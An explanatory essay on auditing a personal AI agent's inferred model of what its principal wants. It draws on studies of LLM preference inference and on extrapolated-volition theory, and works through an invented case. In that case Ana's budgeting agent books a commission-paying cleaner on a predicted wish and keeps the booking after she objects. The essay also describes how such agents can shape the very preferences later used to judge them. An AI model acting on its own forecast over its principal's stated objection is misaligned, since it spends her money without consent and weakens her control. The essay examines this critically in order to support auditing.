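# Auditing and contesting a personal AI agent's model of what its principal would want

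## What the agent's model of its principal is, and what counts as an error in it

A personal AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for one person, such as reading messages, comparing prices, making bookings and paying bills. To do this without asking about every detail, it needs some picture of that person. Part of the picture comes directly from what the person has told it, and the rest is inference about what they probably meant, what they tend to like and, in more ambitious designs, what they would want if they had the time and knowledge to think the matter through. Auditing the picture means checking it against the person, and contesting it means objecting to part of it and having the objection count. Both are difficult without a clear account of what the picture contains and what would make part of it wrong.

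In an invented example, Ana's agent manages her household budget, and she has told it that she wants to save money. It has also recorded that she pays for grocery delivery on most weeknights and that she complained in April about losing her Saturdays to housework. It has concluded that on reflection she would rather pay for services that save her time. One of these, a weekly cleaner, pays a commission to the agent's vendor, the company that builds or runs it. Ana is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The user model is everything the agent holds or computes about Ana that affects what it does, whether or not anyone has written it down. An entry is one written statement in the part of the user model that Ana can read.

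The commission gives the vendor a reason to welcome the agent's conclusion, but it doesn't make the conclusion false, and a cleaner may be what Ana needs.

### From a remark to a conclusion

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, describe two steps by which a system gets from a message to a user model. In their example, Alice asks a language model to help her write an email asking her manager for sick leave. The system first extracts the facts her messages state, such as that she wants help with this email. From those facts it then infers things she didn't mention, such as her role at work, how she gets on with her manager and something about her health. In a related illustration, a user who is off sick offers to send a client handoff the same evening, and the system infers that she may feel pressure to work through her illness.

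The facts from the extracting step are observations, which the agent recorded from what its principal said or did. The later conclusions about the principal are inferences, which the principal never stated. Monteiro and colleagues use the word "memory" only for the extracted facts. They point out that Alice's email contains very little information about her relationship with her manager, so most of an inference about that relationship comes from the model's general knowledge of workplaces and how people in them write to one another. An inference about Alice is therefore partly a claim about people who write emails like hers.

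Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents that would answer questions about home energy as those people would. The interviews had not covered electric cars. When a later question proposed slower car charging at times of low renewable generation, people who objected worried about needing the car, sometimes urgently, while the agents talked about benefits to the electricity grid. When the agents lacked a specific fact about their principal, they tended to fill the gap by citing that person's "core values".

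Ana's agent has gone one step further than Alice's. "Ana paid for delivery on Tuesday" is an observation. "Ana is short of time" is an inference about her present life. "Given time to think, Ana would rather pay for cleaning than keep the money" is a predicted wish, which is an agent's inference that its principal has a certain reflective wish. A reflective wish is what a person would want after more information, time and thought.

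Some of these statements are easier to check than others. A bank record can refute the observation about Tuesday, and Ana or her diary can largely settle whether she is short of time. The predicted wish describes a state of mind that she may never enter, so there is no record to check it against. A principal can also object to a true statement. When Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences from their own chat histories, some discomfort came from inferences that people found wrong or distorting, and some came from accurate ones that they wanted hidden or thought the system had no right to know. Improving accuracy would not resolve the objection to accurate inferences, because it concerns who may hold and use a fact.

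### Where the user model resides

An agent's model of its principal is easiest to inspect when it is a written profile. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework that grades agents' capabilities, assigns its lowest personalisation tier to agents that apply preferences from a user profile or configuration file, such as a language, font size or coding style. At the next tier, the agent infers preferences within a single session. In the framework's example, a shopper sorts items by price, and the agent applies the same filter to later searches. If the agent doesn't record that inference, there is nothing to inspect after the session ends.

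Some systems retrieve a person's past words verbatim, and others keep paraphrased summaries, as ChatGPT's saved memories do. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) lists the main ways to give an agent a person's implicit preferences, which are those the person shows without stating. Developers can put examples of the person's behaviour into the prompt, have the agent look up relevant records as needed, or train a separate component that turns behaviour into a structured representation of preferences. The network itself can also contain a user model. Training a model on a person's history changes its weights, and even without such training the network computes internal states as it processes the person's chats. Those states may encode a conclusion about the person that isn't written down anywhere.

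Deleting an entry may not stop the agent from making the same inference again. If Ana removes "prefers time to money" from her profile, the agent can draw the same conclusion from the same stored chats. An auditor has to test whether the agent's behaviour follows the entries at all.

### What Ana says, what she does and what she would want

Stated preferences are what a person says they want, and revealed preferences are what their choices show. Economists have long argued over which is the better guide, and the question now matters in practice for AI agents. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, write instructions for an AI agent that would later choose for them, and then make 13 more choices of a similar kind. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received only the earlier choices, and another received only the written instructions.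 The first correctly predicted 74% of the new choices, and the second 71%. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions.

The average result did not hold for everyone. Choices worked better for about half of the people, instructions worked better for a quarter, and there was no difference for the remaining quarter. When people were asked to pick which agent should act for them, they chose the better one at a rate not significantly above chance. Ellis and Huang also reran the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and found that when a person's words and choices pointed to different answers, Claude was more likely than GPT to follow the words. So whether an agent gives more weight to Ana's remark about saving than to her delivery orders may depend partly on which company's model her vendor licensed.

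That experiment used people's next choices as its standard, which leaves open whether they would stand by those choices. Choices reflect several things at once. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, longer commitments that belong to a person's identity, and abstract values. It cites a large literature on present bias, the tendency to plan to wait for the larger of two rewards while both are distant, then take the smaller one when it comes within reach. Ana's ten o'clock grocery orders might show what she cares about most deeply or that she is hungry and tired at that hour, and her payment records would look the same either way.

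An informed preference is what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts. The standard example comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an early paper on what goal to give a very powerful AI. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision (box A) from his "volition" (box B). Someone who knows where the diamond is and hands over box A has done what Fred asked without helping him. Arbital, a reference wiki on AI alignment, gives a more everyday example in its page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, in which a friend asks for orange juice, the refrigerator holds only lemonade, and you bring the lemonade.

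The same wiki page extends the idea from missing facts to missing arguments and self-knowledge. Someone bent on revenge against a rival family might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to a society. Someone who campaigns against green shoes out of apparent goodwill might stop on seeing how much bitterness drove the campaign. The preferences a person would still hold with more facts, arguments and self-knowledge are their reflective preferences, and extrapolating their present wishes in this way gives their extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should pursue the extrapolated volition of humanity as a whole, and only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. A personal agent needs to extrapolate only its principal's wishes.

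Yudkowsky also offered three measures of how much to rely on an extrapolation, which he called ad hoc. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance they would readily agree, at medium distance they would need long education and argument, and at long distance they would find the wish incomprehensible. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolation's result is. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone will want a banana if and only if they don't get one.

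Fred's case has almost none of these, which makes it a misleading model for Ana's. There is a fact about where the diamond is. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith points out that a mistake is easy to define when a person has a settled aim and picks the wrong means to it. His example is Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. Most other cases used to motivate idealised preferences also require resolving conflicts inside the person. Ana may be ignorant of some facts, such as how many hours she spends cleaning. But if she knew them all, she would still have to weigh her Saturdays against her savings, and there is no existing weighting for her to discover.

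What, then, would make the agent's entry about her false? Four answers are available, and they can disagree about the same entry.

### The principal rejects it now

On this standard, an auditor shows Ana the sentence and asks her whether it is right. This takes little effort and gives immediate evidence from the person with the closest access to the matter. Yudkowsky defended a similar rule for dealings between people. He argued that a helpful friend should not extrapolate Fred's wishes beyond the point where Fred would readily agree, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it. He thought people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering with others for their own good. He expressly declined to apply the rule to "genies". Whether an agent must obey an objection is also a different question from whether the objection shows an error.

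A user may reject an agent's advice for several reasons. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, examines this problem for what he calls personalised AI advisers, which advise each user according to the user's own values instead of values chosen by the developer. Lang's adviser keeps two models, one of the user as they are and one of the self they aspire to be, and gives whatever advice it predicts will narrow the gap. Suppose a host offers a meat dish to a user who is a lapsed vegetarian. The adviser appeals to the user's vegetarian ideal, and the user replies that this ideal isn't theirs. Lang sees three possible explanations: the models were wrong from the start, they were accurate until the user's values changed, or they are still accurate and the user denies the ideal out of weakness of will or self-ignorance. He calls the resulting dilemma the Anchoring Problem, because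 an adviser that always defers to the user will indulge every lapse, while one that never defers will miss every real change of mind.

His remedy is "co-reasoning", an ongoing exchange in which adviser and user owe each other reasons. If a user says "I never believed that", this suggests the model was wrong, while "I no longer believe that" suggests the user's values have changed. The user has to justify the claim that their values have changed, but not the new values themselves. A sudden, large and unexplained change needs more explanation than a small one. Feeling that they have betrayed themselves is evidence of weakness of will, while feeling estranged from the old ideal is evidence of real change. If the evidence is inconclusive, the adviser leaves its models unchanged and waits for more.

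The explanation from weakness of will and self-ignorance is the main problem for an auditor, because the agent can use it to dismiss any objection. If the agent may attribute Ana's "no" to self-ignorance, no answer she gives can count against the entry. Lang partly guards against this by requiring the adviser to state its grounds for doubt, which must match how the system actually reached its view. Language models do not yet meet that requirement reliably. Lang's account also creates a difficulty for Ana's agent, because by default he wants the adviser to support the outlook that the user has deliberately endorsed, and Ana has endorsed saving. On the usual picture of weak will, the savings plan is her better judgment and paying to avoid chores is the lapse, so an agent that attributes her protest to weakness has the two reversed. To justify that explanation, it would need evidence that saving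 is the value she has outgrown.

A principal's approval of their agent's model is weaker evidence than an objection. Of the 12 people in Fell's study, 10 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. In the same survey, they answered questions about new scenarios, which Fell put separately to their agents. The pairs of answers ranged from almost complete disagreement in direction to full agreement. The agents never chose a neutral answer, although their principals sometimes did. The agents also took strong positions more often than the people did, and their answers were far more alike. On the proposal to slow car charging, whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent was in favour. No participant could have noticed any of this, since each saw only one agent.

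Fell suspects the Barnum effect, people's tendency to see a general description as specific to them. Participants also moved towards their agents' views. One man had opposed automated control of his appliances, but after reading his agent's answer he decided that he really objected to control by a third party. The answer may have helped him state his existing view more precisely, or it may have given him a new one. The study is small, and Fell warns that the follow-up survey is not a fixed standard of truth either, because opinions on unfamiliar topics change from one survey to the next. Still, if Ana agrees with "you value your time", her agreement is poor evidence for the statement, because most working people would accept it.

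### The principal regrets the act later

A person can also judge from experience. Ana might cancel the cleaner after a month, complain, or tell an interviewer in the autumn that she wishes she had kept the money. This evidence is better in one way than her reaction to a sentence on a screen, because by then she knows what the service is like.

Kanwal and Tran give the idea a formal shape. Write θ_t for a person's preferences at time t, and τ for the whole course of events up to a final time T. Let D(τ; θ_T) measure how dissatisfied the person is with that course of events when they judge it by the preferences they hold at the end. It is high if they would then judge some readily available revision of events to be better. The system's conduct is acceptable only if

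D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where ε is the amount of regret that somebody has decided to tolerate.

In the same framework, a person's preferences at each step depend on their earlier preferences and beliefs, the state of the world, what the AI did and how the interface presented it. The agent's conduct therefore helps to produce θ_T, the preferences used to judge that conduct. An agent can keep regret low either by choosing what Ana will be glad of or by changing her so that she is glad of what it chose. Kanwal and Tran accept that some influence is unavoidable, so they want further limits besides the one on regret, including limits on manipulation and on distortion of a person's beliefs.

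The effect can occur even if the vendor doesn't intend it. Psychologists have found that people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak, and that they persist with things they have already spent money on. Lang describes a related hazard he calls the interference problem. Users who think an adviser is smarter than they are, or knows them better than they know themselves, may accept a false claim about themselves, which can then come true. Even if Ana didn't value time above money when her agent told her she did, she may well do so six months later.

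Regret can also miss errors. Ana's statement lists what she paid for the cleaner but not the deposit she might have had by December, so she may not regret a loss she never sees. Regret doesn't always show a bad prediction either, since an unreliable cleaner could make her regret a choice that suited her. And it arrives after the act, which is too late for a non-refundable contract. An alternative is to allow only acts that are at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might come to hold. Kanwal and Tran discuss a criterion of this kind from earlier work and object that inaction always passes it, so it would often recommend doing nothing. Ana's agent would then never book anything, which would make it useless to her.

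### A better-informed version of the principal would reject it

Fred's case suggests judging a prediction by what the person would say if they knew more, without waiting for them to regret the result. The closest thing to direct evidence is to give them the missing information and see how they respond. An auditor could show Ana the hours she spends on housework, the yearly price of the cleaner, how that would affect her savings target, and the commission. If she then turns the service down, the prediction was wrong.

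This works at what Yudkowsky called short distance, where a brief explanation is enough. Even then, the result depends on who selects the facts. A vendor that presents the hours but omits the commission will get a different answer about what Ana would want than one that presents both.

The standard of what a better-informed principal would want becomes less reliable as that version gets further from the actual person, because some information changes the person who receives it. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert them too would call the change brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards, so it is unclear whether their better-informed self should have read it. Discounting persuasion that would work whatever its content would not exclude the novel,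 which works because of its content. It is also hard to settle the question neutrally, since on this view there is no independent truth about a person's values to check against.

Carlsmith takes the case further with "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a galaxy-sized brain to hold it. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with an intricate play of light whose appeal he can't explain to the original Joe, who would prefer a world of happy puppies. By construction, the original Joe would agree with galaxy Joe if he were enhanced in the same way, but he still has reason to wonder whether the enhancement would discover his values or replace them.

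Suppose Ana's agent correctly predicts that she would want to hire a cleaner after reading forty good, accurate essays on the value of free time, but would refuse after reading forty such essays on financial independence. "What Ana would want if better informed" then has two answers, and whoever chooses the essays determines which one the agent reaches.

Yudkowsky argued that, for a superintelligence acting on behalf of everyone, an extrapolated "do this" should lose force much faster than an extrapolated "don't" as distance and spread increase. Applied to a household budget, this rule would let an agent give a warning based on a predicted wish with much less evidence than it would need to make a purchase. If the agent expects Ana to regret a loan, it has grounds to tell her. If it expects her to love having a cleaner, it can mention the idea, but that expectation alone doesn't justify booking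 one.

### A process of reflection that the principal chose would reject it

The account so far leaves out who decides how the reflecting is done. Yudkowsky's definition addresses this by requiring that the wish be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Whether Fred wants a given desire to count therefore has to be settled before asking what his desires add up to. Carlsmith goes further, writing that your hypothetical selves can't tell you what to value "unless you choose to let them". If he is right, a prediction of what Ana would want on reflection has no authority of its own, and it can at most forecast the result of a process that she would recognise as hers. That process might consist of living for a while, talking to people and learning things, and forecasting its result reliably might require something close to running it.

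People do set up small-scale processes for making decisions. Ana might have a rule that before she takes on any regular cost, she tracks her spending for a month, talks to her sister and then waits a week. An auditor can check whether the rule is hers, whether it is older than the agent's conclusion, whether she followed it, and what she decided. If the agent predicted a "yes" and she then decided "no", the entry in the agent's model was wrong, and the auditor can prove it with dated evidence.

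However, most people have no such rule, and a vendor's default template with an "I agree" button could easily be mistaken for one. There is also a regress, because choosing a good way to reflect requires the values that the reflection was supposed to clarify. If Ana chooses the method now, her present confusions will shape it, and her idealised self can't choose it until someone has settled which idealisation counts.

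Lang objects that letting users personalise the method by which the adviser accepts or challenges changes in their values would be self-defeating. If the adviser approved a revision of that method, it would give up the authority on which it had approved the revision. Lang therefore does not let users change the method. The two positions conflict, and each has a drawback for auditing. Outsiders can examine a fixed public method once for all its users, but the vendor wrote it and may have tuned it. A method that Ana wrote avoids the vendor's involvement but is harder to examine at scale.

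The most debated objection is path dependence. A person's reflection may end in different places depending on the order in which they hear the arguments, the company they keep, or their mood. Yudkowsky granted a version of this in 2004, when he wrote that alternative histories of the same Fred would probably design different AIs. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a paper on eliciting values through dialogue, starts from research that describes preferences as seldom fully formed in advance and as taking shape while people reflect. If Ana first has a long talk with a colleague who burned out, she may decide to hire a cleaner, but if she first talks to her sister, who paid off a mortgage at forty, she may decide to save the money. If honest reflection could lead her to either decision, "on reflection, Ana would rather pay" is neither true nor false, and the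 agent's mistake is recording an answer at all.

The usual defence is that extrapolated wishes can diverge on some questions and still agree on others. In the example on Arbital's page, people's extrapolated wishes may never agree about pizza toppings, so a helper should leave toppings alone, but nobody wants the pizza poisoned. Similarly, however Ana's thinking develops, she won't end up wanting to pay double for the same cleaning or to miss her rent. A critic can reply that the area of agreement might be small, and nobody has settled the empirical question of how small, even for household budgets. Under this defence, the agent should still leave the choice to the person where agreement is uncertain.

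An agent could try to measure the uncertainty by simulating Ana's reflection many times with different conversations and counting the outcomes. But the agents in Fell's study varied much less than the people they stood for, and Fell notes the same lack of variation in other work with other models. If simulated reflections also vary too little, a hundred simulations in which Ana wants a cleaner might agree only because the same model produced them all.

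### One cleaning service, four verdicts

Suppose that in May Ana's agent books the weekly cleaner based on the entry "On reflection, Ana would rather pay for services that save her time." Ana reads the entry that evening and says it is wrong because she wants to save money. By the standard of present rejection, the agent has made an error, but it lets the booking stand.

In August an interviewer asks whether she regrets it. She doesn't, and she has got used to her Saturdays. If later regret is the test, the entry looks correct. But she formed that opinion over three months that the agent brought about, and nobody has shown her how much her savings account would have held otherwise.

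In September Ana's sister finds out about the commission and about another cleaner who charges two thirds of the price. Ana says she would have hired the other cleaner had she known. The agent had recorded in a single entry that Ana would pay to save time and that she would buy this particular service. Under the informed standard, the first claim still holds and the second is wrong.

Ana's own rule was to track for a month, talk to her sister and wait a week, but that never happened. By that standard the entry was unsupported in May. It is harder to test now because Ana would be doing the tracking after a summer of having a cleaner.

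Someone defending the entry could answer each of these verdicts by switching to another. Ana objected in May, but they could say she would thank the agent later. If she had regretted it in August, they could say she would have felt differently with all the facts. If the facts had put her off, they could say longer reflection would have changed her mind. The claim can't be shown to be wrong as long as nobody has to say which standard it rests on. To make it testable, the agent would have to make a prediction before acting that Ana could check by the end of the week, such as "Shown the price, the hours and the commission, Ana will say yes."

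## Writing the inferred wishes down with their evidence

Ana can check a prediction only if it is written as a sentence, with a date and some account of where it came from. But a language model can go from her delivery orders to a booking without stating anything about her, and an explanation it writes afterwards may have little to do with what led to the booking. Several research groups have built systems that first write down statements about a person and then work from them, mostly to make assistants more helpful and only incidentally to make them easier to audit.

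### From a screenshot to a sentence

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes software that watches what a person does on a computer and keeps a running list of plain-English statements about them, called a general user model. The person can read and edit the list, and assistants or other applications can search it.

The software starts from observations, such as a screenshot, a notification or an email, each recorded with its source, time and an identifier. A filter first blocks material that the person would probably not expect the software to record, such as a banking password. From what remains, a language model writes a rationale, then a statement, then a confidence score. In one example, screenshots showed the paper's first author switching between a draft and a video of an ice cream recipe. The model's rationale was that he appeared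 distracted, and its statement was that he periodically views ice cream recipes while writing. Because the model generates the rationale first, the rationale is at least an input to the statement rather than a justification added afterwards, though it can still be a bad reason.

The model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and the software rescales the score to between 0 and 1. Shaikh and colleagues have the model write out its score because the probabilities that a model assigns internally to its next words tend to be overconfident. In their example, a wedding invitation on the screen yields "User is invited to friend's wedding" with confidence 1.0 and "User needs to buy or rent a suit for the wedding" with confidence 0.4. The invitation states the first, and the model guessed the second, but the list presents both in the same form, so a reader who sees only the list has to use the scores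 to tell which is which.

Each statement also gets a decay score, α, for how quickly it goes stale. When the software searches the list, it multiplies a statement's relevance by

exp(−α · k · age),

where k is 2 and age is in days. At α = 0.1, a statement keeps about a quarter of its weight after a week and less than 1% after a month, so Ana's April complaint would hardly register by June unless something had refreshed it. Elsewhere in the same paper a decay factor of 1.0 marks a fact that lasts, such as being a PhD student, which is the opposite convention. Anyone auditing such a list would need to know which one the software applied. Decay also changes only how easily a search finds a statement, and an old statement stays in the list.

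New statements prompt a search for related old ones, and a language model then rewrites them together. An auditor should watch this step most closely. In the paper's example, one statement said the user viewed recipes while writing, and a new one said the user had messaged ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. Each had a confidence of 6 out of 10. The model merged them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", at 10 out of 10 and with a lower decay score. This turned two modest statements into a claim about a habit, and added a judgement that had appeared only in a rationale. The claim may well be true of this user, a paper author who admits to looking at the recipes. But the same step could take some delivery orders and one complaint about Saturdays and return "Ana would rather pay than lose time" at full confidence. The software keeps statements whose confidence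 has fallen to zero, although searches skip them by default. An auditor of Ana's agent would want the earlier wordings too.

A closer parallel to Ana's case arose when Shaikh and colleagues ran the software on people's email. One participant had occasionally ordered food through delivery services, and the software inferred that this person valued convenience and was willing to pay for it. It didn't specify how much they would pay, for which conveniences, or what they would give up.

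### Linking an inference to the message behind it

The Reflective Layer, the tool Monteiro and colleagues used to show ChatGPT users inferences from their own histories, adapts this design for human readers. A smaller model extracts facts and gives each one a title, a category and a link to its source message. A stronger model, given related earlier facts, draws inferences and files each one under identity, psychometric traits, interests, behavioural patterns, relationships or goals. A reader can trace any inference back through the facts to the user's own words.

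For the user who is off sick, the tool gives its inference about work pressure a confidence of 78% and a sensitivity of 84%. Below the inference, it shows the supporting fact and a note that the software drew a conclusion about health and stress at work from a practical writing request. The model bases the sensitivity score on the type of information inferred, the social setting it belongs to, whether the user would expect anyone to infer it, and the harm its disclosure could do. These criteria come from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, under which a flow of information is acceptable if it fits the norms of the setting. Monteiro and colleagues use the score to decide what a person should look at first, not to measure how private something is.

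Scoring inferences catches sensitive information that filtering inputs misses. Shaikh and colleagues' software blocks sensitive material before it draws any conclusions, which works for a password. But a request for help with an email can contain nothing a filter would stop and still lead a model to infer something sensitive.

The links are most useful for catching errors about whose words the evidence contains. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool attributed a detail from it to the participant. Another had brainstormed about acting for a business class, and the tool recorded acting as an interest. In the email study, the software built a statement from a phishing message and gave it fairly high confidence. A confidence score can't expose these mistakes because the inferences follow reasonably from the text, but a reader who opens the source will see the problem at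 once. An evidence field should therefore name the author of each piece of evidence and the reason it was in the conversation. An advertisement from a cleaning company in Ana's inbox, for example, is evidence about the company rather than about Ana.

Links to messages cannot support every part of an inference, because much of it comes from the model's general knowledge of people, as Alice's case showed. The tool also read at most the 100 most recent conversations in each history and at most four messages from each, taken from the beginning and end. If somebody changed their mind halfway through a long chat, the change could be missing from the evidence.

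The number of statements is also a problem. From 3,746 messages by 18 people, the tool extracted 9,973 facts and generated 7,395 inferences, or about 411 per person. Each participant rated 12 inferences, about 3% of their total. Few people would read 411 statements about themselves carefully, so whoever orders the list largely decides which ones get checked. Ordering by sensitivity suits a study of privacy, but it would not suit Ana. "Prefers convenience" would probably score low on sensitivity, yet her agent spends money based on it.

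### Preferences from edits and values from small talk

A system can also learn from corrections. In 2024, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues introduced the CIPHER algorithm and PRELUDE, a framework for studying the problem. The agent drafts a text such as an email or a summary, the user edits it, and a language model compares the two versions and writes a short description of the preference that would explain the changes. When a similar task comes up, the agent retrieves the descriptions from the closest earlier cases and combines them to guide the new draft, with the aim of reducing editing over time. An edit is better evidence than a screenshot in one respect, because the user has deliberately changed the agent's work. But edits exist only where there's a draft to edit, so Ana may fix the tone of her agent's emails every day without ever seeing its assumption about what her time is worth.

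*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) presents the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT), which infers a person's values from ordinary conversation and shows them to that person. Twenty people chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot prompted to be a curious friend, with no mention of values in its instructions. Each person sent about 159 messages on average. The software then split each log into overlapping groups of four messages, and a language model picked the two most relevant topics from each group. The software arranged these topics on a graph around six areas of life (people, lifestyle, work, education, culture and leisure) and coloured them by how positively the person had talked about them. Clicking on a topic opens the chat excerpts behind it and the model's reasoning.

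The graphs contained 2,207 topics, and 18 of the 20 people agreed that their graph represented their values accurately. Such agreement is easier to get with a graph than with a list of statements. A red dot labelled "work life balance" shows that somebody talked about the subject and was unhappy, but not what they would give up for more free time. If Ana's agent showed her a graph with a large dot for housework, she would have to agree with it, but she still wouldn't know that the agent had decided she wanted a cleaner.

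### How often the statements are right

Shaikh and colleagues had 18 people run the software on their last 200 emails and judge a sample of the statements it produced. Participants marked 76% of them correct. Two simpler versions, one that couldn't search its earlier statements and another that could neither search nor revise them, did about as well, at 73% and 74%. The versions differed more in the accuracy of their confidence scores, which the study measured with the Brier score. This is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the statement was correct and 0 if it wasn't, so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, and the version that could revise its statements but not search them scored 0.36. Participants marked every statement that had the highest confidence as correct, and most of the calibration error came from scores that were too low.

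A score of 0.17 is only slightly better than the 0.18 or so (0.76 × 0.24) that somebody would have got by attaching a confidence of 0.76 to every statement, although they would have needed to know the hit rate in advance. In a second study, five people let the software watch their screens for five days. They judged 79% of the sampled statements correct, but the Brier score was 0.28, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by giving every statement a confidence of 0.5. Shaikh and colleagues call the system well calibrated in both studies and regard underconfidence as the safer fault. It is safer for an assistant deciding whether to interrupt somebody, but an auditor can't read the number as a probability, because 0.5 beside a statement may mean that it is very likely true.

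The Reflective Layer did similarly. Participants agreed that 77% of the 215 inferences they rated were accurate and were neutral on another 7%. The sample wasn't random, since participants chose half of the inferences because they stood out and the software chose the rest for their sensitivity.

All three results are close to three quarters, and all three come from people judging a sentence they were shown. Fell's participants showed how generous such judgements can be. Some of the sentences were also very easy, such as a statement that a participant who researches civil and environmental engineering does research in that field.

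VAPT provides a harder test because its 20 participants described themselves before they saw any of the model's conclusions. They completed Shalom Schwartz's standard questionnaire, which has 57 items covering 19 values, on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". A language model then answered the same items for each person, using only the chats. Its answer matched the person's exactly 30.1% of the time and was within one point 63.6% of the time. Answering at random would match exactly one time in six and come within one point between a third and a half of the time, depending on how extreme the person's answers were. Across the values, the correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.58.

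Accuracy varied widely between values. For achievement, 79% of the model's answers were within a point, compared with 49% for "power over resources", which covers wealth. The model's answers to the three wealth items contradicted one another, whereas people who valued wealth tended to agree with all three. It judged that one participant cared little about being wealthy, citing a cheap kebab he'd had for lunch, but he had rated himself 5 out of 6. For freedom of thought, 75% of the answers were within a point, but a measure of agreement that corrects for chance was 0.01, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is probably because most people rate their freedom of thought highly, so a model can look accurate by answering "high" for everyone, without learning anything about the person.

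Yun and colleagues also found that the model tended to overstate how much people valued autonomy and understate how much they valued tradition and power, a bias they suspect came from its training data. The model also treated values people hadn't mentioned as unimportant to them. One man rated the security and stability of his country at 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never brought it up. Some errors came with high confidence. With 95% confidence, the model inferred from a remark about being embarrassed to exist that a woman cared very much about not being shamed. Its rating was three points off because it had mistaken private shyness for concern about her public image.

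If errors like these carry over to household budgets, they would push Ana's agent towards the cleaner even without a commission. She complains to it about her Saturdays, but her savings leave her account by standing order every month, so she has no reason to mention them. The agent would underrate the saving if it read her silence as indifference, and would underrate it further if it also understated how much people care about wealth.

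The questionnaire is not a perfect standard either. In a blind comparison, 5 of the 20 people preferred the model's chart of their values to the one from their own answers, and some of them realised they had misread items. The participants had an average age of 23 and came through the researchers' own networks, so the bias might look different in older or more traditional people.

With simulated users, the true preferences are known because the experimenter sets them. *AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) defined ten personas with twelve preferences each, such as driving over other transport. An AI agent acted out each preference on a shopping site, a discussion forum or a map. GPT-5 then read the agent's recorded thoughts and actions for each persona and wrote a profile. The profiles covered 51.67% of the true preferences on average, even though the recorded thoughts gave away some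 of the answers. Two people outside the project identified the right preference in 85.83% of cases when shown 60 of the recordings with the preference information removed. Their task was easier, since they had to name only one preference per recording, but their result shows that most of the evidence was in the recordings and that the profiles had missed it.

In 480 new tasks that depended on an unstated preference, agents using Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 18% of the time with the incomplete reconstructed profile, 68% with the complete true profile, and 8% with no profile. They succeeded 83% of the time when given only the preference the task required, so having to choose the right entry from even a complete profile lowered their success rate.

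None of these figures measures how well a system predicts a reflective wish. The statements in the email and screen studies mostly concern people's present lives, and Shin and colleagues' personas had fixed preferences and nothing to reconsider. Yun and colleagues told people to answer "based on who you are, not who you'd like to be", which is sensible for measuring values but excludes the reflective wishes that Ana's agent claims to infer. A good score on describing people would therefore be weak support for the agent's entry about the cleaner.

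### What a memory page leaves out

Monteiro and colleagues cite help pages from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, consulted in April 2026, as examples of interfaces where people can read and delete an assistant's stored memories. Their own tool shows what a language model could infer from someone's chats. It can't reveal what else these companies' systems hold, because a commercial system might form other inferences or keep none. To find out what share of real entries the user never stated, an auditor would have to check each entry in an actual memory store against the user's own messages.

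A readable entry may also fail to reach the agent when it matters, or reach it when it shouldn't. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests whether memory systems learn how a person likes an assistant to work with them. Systems that search a store for relevant memories did no better than having no memory, partly because they could store the right preference but fail to retrieve it when a decision came up. Keeping notes in files worked better, but the agent then applied preferences where they didn't belong. *Leto* (2026) describes a memory system that keeps a short standing profile of the user. It reports that the relevant preference reached the agent in 84% of cases, against 12% to 69% for other systems. Even then, the agent followed it only 64% of the time. The page Ana reads and the text her agent works from can differ, and the next section covers how to test for this.

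### An entry that Ana could dispute

The entry "On reflection, Ana would rather pay for services that save her time" has no date, no evidence and no stated limits. An entry for the same belief could look like this in early May, before the agent has booked anything.

| Field | Entry of 4 May |
|---|---|
| Claim | Predicted wish. Shown the price, the hours she spends on cleaning and the commission, Ana will say yes to a one-month trial of a weekly cleaner. |
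| Evidence | For: her message of 12 April about losing her Saturdays to housework; grocery deliveries on most weeknights. Against: she has said that she wants to save money, and she has never asked about cleaners. Assumed without evidence: someone who pays for delivery will also pay for cleaning. |
| Confidence | 0.55. The agent expects about 55 in 100 predictions like this one to come true. |
| Scope | Cleaning at home. Doesn't cover other paid services or the choice of company. |
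| Expiry | 31 May, or earlier if her income or savings target changes. |
| Permitted acts | Raise the idea once, with the three facts in the claim and a cheaper alternative. No booking, no payment, no passing the entry to anyone else. |
| Refuted if | She sees the facts and says no, or hasn't said yes by 11 May. |

Ana can now reject part of the entry without rejecting all of it. She might accept both pieces of evidence but deny the assumption that joins them, for example because she has groceries delivered to avoid a long bus ride and doesn't mind cleaning. Listing the evidence against the claim matters because a system that looks only for support will usually find some. The scope stops the agent from treating her need for a cleaner as a reason to hire the cleaner that pays the agent's vendor. The deadline stops it from counting her silence as consent. If she says yes, that confirms only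 the entry's claim about how she would respond to a short briefing. She might think differently after a year of reflection.

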